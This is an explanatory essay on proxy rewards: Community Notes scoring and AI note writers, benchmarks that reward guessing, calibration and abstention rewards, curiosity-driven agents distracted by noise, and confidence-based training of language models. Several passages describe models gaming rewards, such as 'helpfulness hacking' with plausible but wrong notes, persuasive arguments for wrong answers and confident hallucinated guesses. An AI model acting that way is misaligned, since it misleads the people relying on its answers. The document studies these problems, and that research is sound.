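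Giving better raters more influence won't necessarily make Community Notes more truthful. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, track the quality scores that the model has learned from all raters. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 American election, their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings on widely rated notes to match the existing model's accuracy. But accuracy here means agreement with the ratings, because, as they say, note quality has no ground truth. If most raters believe the same myth, the method could give less weight to the few who know better.

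The opposite failure occurs when a true claim divides people. If Note A were an accurate, well-sourced correction of a false rumour about vote counting, but one side welcomed the note and the other rejected it, it would still score 0 and the rumour would stay up without a note. Renée DiResta built an AI writer to correct rumours about the 2026 midterm elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, published in Agents of Influence, she writes that accuracy and neutral wording did not guarantee that raters would approve a note.

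Withholding a divisive note is a safer mistake than publishing a false one, and a system that published divisive notes would probably lose the trust of the side that rejected them. But withholding them leaves readers without corrections on some of the subjects where partisan falsehoods do the most harm.

X's rules for AI writers widen this gap. A writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, while 20% allows 500. A note that gets many ratings but no agreement lowers the hit rate, so an AI writer can write far more notes if it avoids subjects that divide raters.

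The Community Writer is similarly selective. Before drafting a note, it uses a model to predict which posts will end up with a helpful note, and on the largest feed it drops 83% of posts. The developers trained this model on whether past posts had received such a note, so posts that needed no correction have the same label as posts whose corrections split the raters.

Organised groups can also exploit the need for agreement. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note refuting the channel's false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had been rated helpful within about three hours, but it lost that status about a day after the appeal. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, though the reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. New accounts pose a particular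 problem because the model treats raters as politically neutral until it has enough of their ratings. Goyal and colleagues point out that neutral raters affect a note's score most.

Training a model on the score also risks what Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking", in which the model could learn to write notes that seem neutral and well researched but are wrong. The language models in Wen and colleagues' experiment similarly learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers. As Goodhart's law suggests, careful wording and good links become weaker evidence of real research once models are trained to maximise the score. Li and colleagues also expect a model that simply maximises the score to settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and suggest rewarding it for novelty as well.

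They also propose helping raters check notes, for example by having one AI system attack a note's claims and sources while another defends them. Raters can already open the linked sources, but they are volunteers with limited time, and AI writers are giving them more notes to judge.

It is not known whether helpfulness hacking has begun. Miller and colleagues report how often raters approved the Community Writer's notes, how quickly it wrote them and how many people saw them, but not how many were accurate. Li and Bakker graded the websites that notes cited rather than the claims in the notes. The most direct test would be for outside experts to fact-check a random sample of the notes that X has shown and compare the error rates of CN Grok, the standard Grok and human writers.

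## Tests that reward guessing, and scoring that rewards honest confidence

Even without human judges, a reward for correct answers can teach a model false confidence if "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) partly blame this scoring for hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence.

### Why guessing wins

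Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday, and gives 1 point for the right date and 0 for either a wrong date or "I don't know". A random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

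Tests influence models indirectly, because developers use test scores to decide which data, methods and finished models to keep. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though under its marking guide that answer might still score lower than one containing errors.

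OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below show their scores recalculated with a penalty for each wrong answer.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
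| Score with 1 point off per error | −4 | −51 |
| Score with 3 points off per error | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model despite making nearly three times as many mistakes. With either penalty, it scores far lower, and a model that abstained on every question would outscore both.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing earns the best score under this marking scheme. Their proof can't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers trying to raise benchmark scores, and some of it has an earlier source.

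### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining, the initial training on predicting text, would give a model a tendency to write falsehoods even if every statement in the training text were true.

Their proof turns the model into a classifier, a program that sorts statements into valid and invalid. Half the statements it has to sort are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The proof then links the errors the model writes to the mistakes this classifier makes:

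error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's mistake rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − miscalibration

The second term is small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The third measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to shrink it. That leaves the classifier's mistake rate. A good model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model can't work out a person's birthday if it has never seen it.

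For facts like these, the proof gives a rough minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how often the next item would be new. A model that imitates its source will write about new people as often as the source does, and will have to make up their birthdays.

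This minimum applies to models that closely match their training text, and later training can make the match less close. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would imitate ordinary writing poorly. Some errors also have causes other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counted them correctly.

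The mathematical definition of truth is also limited. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defined a fact as anything the source of the training text might contain. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but assumes that the training text has no errors. Real training text contains many, and models repeat some of them.

### A penalty with a stated threshold

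To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when p is greater than t.

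When t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 9.

Several school and university entrance exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the main benchmarks instead of creating more special tests for hallucination, and to state the threshold in each question. Without a stated threshold, a model has no information about how cautious it should be.

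Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a simple consistency check, in which a model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores without and with the check.

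| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Most of the reversal comes from the penalty itself, since the check also improved penalised scores when the question didn't mention scoring. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. It raised Grok 4's penalised score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, which suggests that the models held back some of their weaker guesses.

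With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models answered too often without the check. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A model also has to judge how likely it is to be right, and instructions alone did not make these models good at that.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models on correctness alone. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer. They had a model state its confidence, from 0 to 1, after each answer, and used this reward:

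reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

The reward is the answer's correctness, 1 or 0, minus the square of the difference between correctness and stated confidence. A right answer stated with 0.9 confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, while a wrong one stated with the same confidence earns 0 − 0.81 = −0.81. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

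If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its average reward is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

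An answer that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.36 on average if the model's stated confidence is 0.6, but only about 0.24 if it is 0.95 and 0.20 if it is 0.2. An answer that is 30% likely to be right scores at most 0.09 on average.

A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the gap between confidence and correctness rather than its square, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by claiming to be certain.

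A proper scoring rule isn't enough by itself, either. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer certain to be wrong, state zero confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer at 60% confidence would lose 0.24 on average. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive to answer wrongly. The same reward doesn't always remove it under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, whose penalties have no upper limit. There, the honest answer at 60% would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

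Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on either HotpotQA or mathematics problems. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence. They then measured calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy to get a calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

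| Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | | Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | | Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
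| | | Calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | Accuracy | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| | | Calibration error | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The new reward lowered accuracy by less than a point on the kind of questions used in training. On other datasets, accuracy was 2.3 points higher in one case and 1.6 points lower in the other. Training on correctness alone made the model less well calibrated on other datasets than it was before training.

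A low calibration error doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time could state 62% confidence in every answer and have no calibration error. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA the figure was 50% after training on correctness alone, no better than chance, and 69% with the new reward. In mathematics, a separate model trained to judge the answers reached 78%, compared with 67% for the new reward, but using it means running two large models.

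Simply asking the model to think about its uncertainty made much less difference. On HotpotQA, this lowered the calibration error of the model trained only on correctness from 0.37 to 0.34. Even the model trained with the new reward was often overconfident on unfamiliar datasets and sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the model abstain instead of stating a number. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. They compared this with a two-level reward that gave −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

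Their training method generates several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one reply is wrong and another abstains, the two-level reward gives both −1, so training favours neither. The three-level reward gives them −1 and 0, so training makes abstention more likely. If two replies are right and one abstains, the average under the three-level reward is about 0.67, so training makes abstention less likely.

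The next table averages results over four question sets. The Llama model could use retrieved documents, while the Qwen model relied only on what it had learned. The last column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama, two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
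| Llama, three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, two-level reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-level reward nearly eliminated abstention in both models, as expected from the argument about guessing. The three-level reward greatly reduced errors but also lowered the number of right answers. Qwen gave fewer right answers than before training.

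Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention with 0.5 and penalising it with −0.5, and concluded that 0 gave the best balance. If abstaining earns 0.5, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. At −0.5, that threshold falls to 25%. The researchers judged the results by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. On CRAG, the question set used for training, the model trained with the neutral reward scored 37.2 by this measure and the one trained with the positive reward scored 34.7. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would score −1.6 and 3.1, so the model that abstained more often would do better. The right amount of abstention therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be.

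A fixed reward for abstaining trains a model for a single confidence threshold. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) instead trains models to follow explicit confidence targets. It reports fine control over the target and competitive calibration, with general abilities largely intact. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning and abstain for a fixed reward.

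Other recent results are less encouraging. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), also from October, reported inconclusive results from reinforcement learning. One difficulty arises when no sampled reply abstains. Suppose the reward for answering is correctness minus the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 then lowers every reply's reward by 0.25, but comparing each reply with the group's average cancels the change, so the model gets no signal that mistakes are now penalised more heavily. The paper doesn't establish that this caused its results, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) also concerns the loss of the learning signal.

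A separate program that learned which answers to show did better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where it showed more answers and a smaller share of them were wrong. On another dataset it ranked answers better by confidence but still lost points overall, because it had learned its confidence levels on different questions.

### Adoption, users and missing answer keys

Benchmarks that penalise errors exist, but few appear on the main leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which says that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". Developers have little reason to be the first to train models to abstain when unsure, because those models would score lower on accuracy and rank below rivals that guess. Changing the main benchmarks would remove this disadvantage, but the people who run them would have to agree.

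Stating the threshold also makes a test less like ordinary use. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model could follow thresholds perfectly in a test and still be too willing to answer when someone asks about a drug dose without stating a threshold. Tests with unstated penalties could measure how well a model judges when to answer, but their designers would have to decide how harmful each mistake is.

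Users may also dislike a model that abstains as often as the trained Qwen model, which declined to answer more than two-thirds of questions. They may prefer a chatbot that always answers, especially since human evaluators can approve convincing wrong answers. These experiments counted right answers, errors and abstentions, but did not measure users' reactions. Users might accept stated confidence more easily because they still get an answer and can decide whether to rely on it. A model can also leave out the doubtful part, for example by saying that a birthday is in autumn without naming a day.

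The hardest limit is that all these rewards need an answer key, and even careful keys contain mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty, for example because a question is ambiguous or websites disagree. Such errors matter more at high thresholds. If the key wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers, an answer that is 92% likely to be true has only about an 89% chance of earning the point. With a threshold of 0.9, the model should then abstain, even though its answer is more than 90% likely to be true.

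Longer replies are harder to mark. In their theory, Kalai and colleagues count a biography with one false date as an error, just like one that is false throughout, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would make more sense. Another language model used as the marker may accept a confident bluff. Requests for advice about a quarrel or a career often have no agreed answer.

Training a model to be honest about its confidence on questions with known answers may also make it more honest on other questions. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model was better calibrated than its rivals on six other datasets, although its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 there. Those datasets also had answer keys, which the researchers needed to measure the error, so the results don't show how well calibrated the model is on questions without known answers.

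## Curiosity-driven agents and the noisy television

A curiosity reward, unlike a reward for correctness, does not need an answer key. Researchers developed this intrinsic reward for agents, which are programs that act in a game or another environment. The agent predicts what will happen next and earns more reward the further its prediction is from the outcome. This works well unless the environment contains something random, such as a television showing static. The static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the agent keeps earning reward for watching it.

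### Rewarding prediction errors

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. This curiosity reward is mainly used in tasks where the ordinary reward is rare. An agent that earns a point only at the exit of a maze learns nothing from its score until it happens to find the exit. A curiosity reward lets it learn before then.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, made the idea work with video images. Their agent has a forward model, a neural network that predicts the next state of the game from the current state and the agent's action. After each action, the agent receives

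curiosity reward = (η / 2) × (distance between predicted and actual next state)²

where η (eta) sets the scale. The model then trains on what happened. With η at 1, a first encounter with an opening door might produce a distance of 2 and a reward of 2. After several openings, the distance might be 0.5 and the reward only 0.125, so the agent does better by going somewhere less familiar.

The researchers tested this in a nine-room 3D maze, where the agent earned 1 point for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. The shortest route took about 270 steps from one starting room and 350 from another. An agent without curiosity never solved the task from either room, while a curious agent always succeeded from the nearer room and achieved a perfect score in 66% of training runs from the farther one.

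In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on curiosity alone got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill and dodge enemies, although the game gave it no reward for doing so. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because dying early kept it in parts of the level it could already predict. It never got past a pit 38% of the way through the level. Crossing the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and the agent always fell in, so its training never included anything beyond that point.

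### Playing without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They left the score out of training and then used it to measure what the agents had learned. They also left out the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can score well in some games just by learning to stay alive.

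The better of two versions outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and the other did so in 70%. An agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. when 2,048 copies of the game ran in parallel. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in two-player Pong, the rallies became so long that the game software malfunctioned and began cycling through background colours.

Random play is a low standard, and the curious agents did worse than that in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Their successes were also partly due to how people design games. In Breakout, each brick the ball destroys leaves a more complicated pattern, while losing every life brings back the familiar full wall. An agent that seeks unfamiliar patterns therefore scores points along the way. Burda and colleagues suggest that many designers arrange their games so that players see new things as they progress.

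### A television in the maze

None of these games showed how badly curiosity-driven agents handle randomness, so the researchers built a test in another nine-room maze, with 1 point for reaching the goal. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agents an extra action that switched it to a random channel.

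Burda and colleagues report that the television "drastically slows down learning", though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently if training ran for long enough.

The difficulty is easiest to see with surprisal, another measure of prediction error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Suppose the television has 32 equally likely channels. The best possible model gives each a probability of 1/32, so the agent earns −log₂(1/32) = 5 bits of surprisal each time it presses the button, and more training can't reduce this. Once the model has learned to predict that a door always opens, the agent earns nothing for opening it. The agent can therefore earn more by changing channels for ever than by exploring rooms that it will eventually understand. The experiments used squared error instead, but that also stays high when the next picture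 is random.

A large prediction error can have several causes. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four:

- The model has seen few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks necessary information or is too simple.
- Training has failed to find the best version of the model.

Only the first is a good reason to explore, but the size of the error doesn't reveal the cause.

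The same paper describes an accidental noisy television in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rewards hundreds of steps apart. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the researchers had the game repeat the previous action at random. Near the boundary between two rooms, the forward model couldn't predict whether the next step would take the agent across, so the agent moved back and forth between them. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward.

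### Changing what the agent predicts

Pathak and colleagues had already tried to keep irrelevant randomness out of the reward. They gave the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will go, but it can't control the leaves and they don't affect it. The researchers wanted the model to track only what the agent could control or what could affect it.

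To do this, they trained a network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. The network reduces each image to a list of numbers, called features, and the forward model predicts these features rather than the image itself. The leaves don't help identify the agent's action, so training does not favour features that represent them. When the researchers replaced 40% of the agent's view with static, the agent still achieved a perfect score on the task with the nearer starting room. A version that predicted pixels directly performed poorly.

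This remedy helps less when the agent can change the television's channel. A new picture reveals that the agent has changed the channel, so the features may need to include the picture. Agents with Pathak's features also learned more slowly in the television maze.

Random network distillation, the method from the second of the two 2018 papers, uses two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second receives the same screen and learns to predict those numbers. The second network's error is the agent's curiosity reward, so the method doesn't involve predicting the future.

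The first network's numbers have no meaning, but it always produces the same ones for the same screen, so the second network can learn to predict them. The second network's error is high for unfamiliar screens and falls as they become familiar. Nobody can predict the next coin toss, but there are only two possible outcomes, so the network can learn the numbers for both.

The researchers compared this method with a reward for prediction errors and with no curiosity reward. The table shows average scores, with the human average for comparison.

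| Game | Random network distillation | Forecasting-error reward | No curiosity reward | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The gains were large in some games and absent in others. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, but it rarely completed the level. To do so, an agent must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors for immediate points.

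Static that never repeats is also harder to filter out than a coin toss, because every screen is new. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) says that random network distillation needs massive amounts of data before it can reliably filter out noise.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

In a second 1991 paper, Schmidhuber rewarded the agent for improving its predictions rather than for prediction error. Researchers call this improvement learning progress. In a hypothetical example, an agent can watch static or study a room it can learn to predict. Its prediction error on the static stays at 1.0, while its error on the room falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and stays there.

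| Visit | Static: error | Static: progress | Room: error | Room: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | – | 0.8 | – |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

If the reward is the error itself, the agent earns more from the static than from the room on every visit, even the first. If the reward is progress, the agent earns nothing from the static and 0.6 from the room. By the fifth visit, it earns nothing from the room either, so it has no reason to stay there.

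Real errors on static would vary from visit to visit. A chance fall from 1.1 to 0.9 would look like progress of 0.2 and earn the agent the same reward as the room. Averaging over many visits reduces this problem but makes the agent slower to detect real progress. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards on problems designed to distract the learner. In the simplest problem, the agent repeatedly chose which of four sources to observe, and used a separate predictor to estimate each source's average. One source was constant, two varied randomly around a fixed average, and one had an average that slowly drifted. An ideal agent would learn the first three and then spend most of its time on the fourth, where there was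 always more to learn.

The researchers used two kinds of predictor. One adjusted its estimate at a fixed rate, while the other adjusted more slowly when its estimates kept switching between too high and too low, which is a sign of noise. With the second kind, rewarding squared error produced an average prediction error of 0.292. Rewarding learning progress produced an error of 0.124, and rewarding the amount by which the predictor changed its estimate, a much simpler measure, produced 0.108.

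Learning progress was also hard to set up. It produced the intended behaviour with fixed-rate predictors under only one of the 12 combinations of averaging periods that the researchers tried. It never did so with self-adjusting predictors, and the agent chose all four sources about equally often. One difficulty is that the error on a drifting source may not fall, because the source keeps moving while the predictor learns. This version of the reward also counted changes in either direction, so random rises in error could earn reward.

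The simpler reward works because the change in an estimate equals the predictor's learning rate times its error. If the rate on a noisy source has dropped to 0.01, an error of 1 gives a reward of 0.01. If the rate on the drifting source is 0.5, an error of 0.3 gives a reward of 0.15. When the predictors had fixed learning rates, the agent went to the noisy source under the same reward. Linke and colleagues therefore recommend building better learners before designing more elaborate rewards. But their agent could observe any source at any time, so these problems did not test whether it could find its way to something worth learning.

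Later methods measure progress in larger environments. Hou, An and Du train a second network to predict how large the forward model's error would have been before its latest update. Their reward is

learning-progress reward = expected error before the update − actual error now

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. If the model usually has an error of 1.0 on static, today's errors will fall above and below that, and the rewards will roughly cancel out. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. They also report that their agent explored more of a noisy 3D maze and scored higher in noisy Atari games than agents with rival methods.

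Even without a television, curiosity may have more effect on how fast an agent learns than on what it can eventually do. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes ten robots trained on a third of the possible combinations in a set of goals. With a related form of curiosity, they achieved 85.1% of the goals they had not practised. Robots without curiosity reached a similar level but took much longer.

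### Curiosity rewards for language models

Language models trained on verifiable answers can settle too early on a few ways of solving problems. *CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, gives a model a bonus for answers to which it assigned a low probability. The confidence reward in the Sydney example did the opposite, reinforcing answers that already had a high probability.

An improbable answer may be original or just wrong, and *CDE* warns that an unlimited bonus could reward poor or inaccurate writing. It therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the original reward. If the cap were one half, a correct answer worth 1 could earn at most 0.5 extra, while a wrong answer worth 0 would earn nothing, however surprising it was. The bonus also shrinks during training, and it affects which correct answers the model finds while correctness still depends on the answer key.

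*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards a model for the consistency of its own reasoning. It adds a bonus for improbable reasoning steps, because comparing answers reveals little once they all look alike. There is no answer key to limit this bonus. A penalty stops a few extremely improbable words from dominating the result but does not test whether those words are true.

It is still unclear how much of the earlier work carries over to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) found that seeking varied answers worked better than random sampling for most combinations of model and task, but adds that it is unknown which exploration methods from games will scale to language models. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that curiosity requires a model of the environment that keeps learning, a reward for improving that model, and actions chosen to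 earn that reward. A bonus for improbable text doesn't meet this standard, because it depends on the probability the language model assigns to its own text rather than on anything it has learned.

Uncertainty can also prompt a system to look for evidence. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent that is unsure how to use an app looks up information about it. The uncertainty is not a training reward, so the agent gains nothing by remaining unsure.

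### Novelty as a proxy for information

Novelty is a proxy for information, as a click is a proxy for interest. It is often a good proxy, since an agent usually has more to learn in a new room than in a familiar one. But an agent can find novelty without learning anything useful. Once the agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous situations still seemed new because they were hard to reach, so the agent had rarely experienced them.

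The comparison with clicks is imperfect. A misleading post can waste a reader's time and give them false beliefs, whereas static wastes an agent's time without giving it false beliefs about the maze.

Learning progress is a closer measure of information than novelty is, but it measures only how much better the agent gets at predicting what it observes. In a maze, this is usually enough, because an agent that opens a door sees what is behind it. With text, the agent observes what people have written. A model could get steadily better at predicting a conspiracy theorist's next post, and be rewarded for it, without learning whether any of the claims were true.

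## Training a language model on its own confidence

Curiosity rewards favour whatever a learner finds hard to predict. In 2025, several groups of researchers did the opposite, rewarding language models for being confident. They wanted to train models on problems without an answer key, because answer keys are expensive and may become impossible to write once models can solve problems that people can't. Confidence seemed a reasonable substitute, since models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar questions and their more confident answers are more often right. But that pattern comes from models not trained to be confident, and Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt that it would hold after such training.

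### Two rewards without an answer key

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards a measure of confidence known as self-certainty. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

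self-certainty = −average of log(V × p)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and p is the probability the model gives to one of them. The average covers every token in the vocabulary at every position in the reply. The result is the average KL divergence from equal probabilities to the model's probabilities.

If a vocabulary has only four tokens and each has a probability of 0.25, V × p is 1 for every token and self-certainty is 0. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, self-certainty is 0.43. It rises to 2.08 if one token has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. As with the confidence reward in the Sydney example, the formula does not depend on which token is right.

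For each problem, Zhao and colleagues had the model write seven replies, and training reinforced those with above-average self-certainty. Some replies would therefore be reinforced even if all seven were wrong. If the replies were scored against an answer key instead, seven wrong ones would all earn 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

Zuo and colleagues (2025) proposed the other reward in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, and each reply earns

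majority-vote reward = 1 if its final answer is the most common one, 0 otherwise

If the question is 17 × 23 and five of eight replies give 381 while three give 391, the wrong replies get a reward of 1 and the right ones get 0. The method rewards the most common answer even if it has less than half the votes. It needs final answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays. "Test-time" refers to training on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

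### Early results

The first results of training on confidence were close to those of training on known answers. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 7,500 mathematics problems with each kind of reward.

| Test | Before training | Known answers | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
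| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, training on the majority vote worked nearly as well as training on known answers. Training on self-certainty scored two to three points lower in mathematics but much higher in programming, which none of the training problems covered. Zhao and colleagues link the programming result to longer replies, in which the model reasoned in ordinary language before writing code.

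A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K when trained with self-certainty as the reward. Before training, it answered chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense, so much of the gain probably came from learning to write readable answers rather than from getting better at mathematics.

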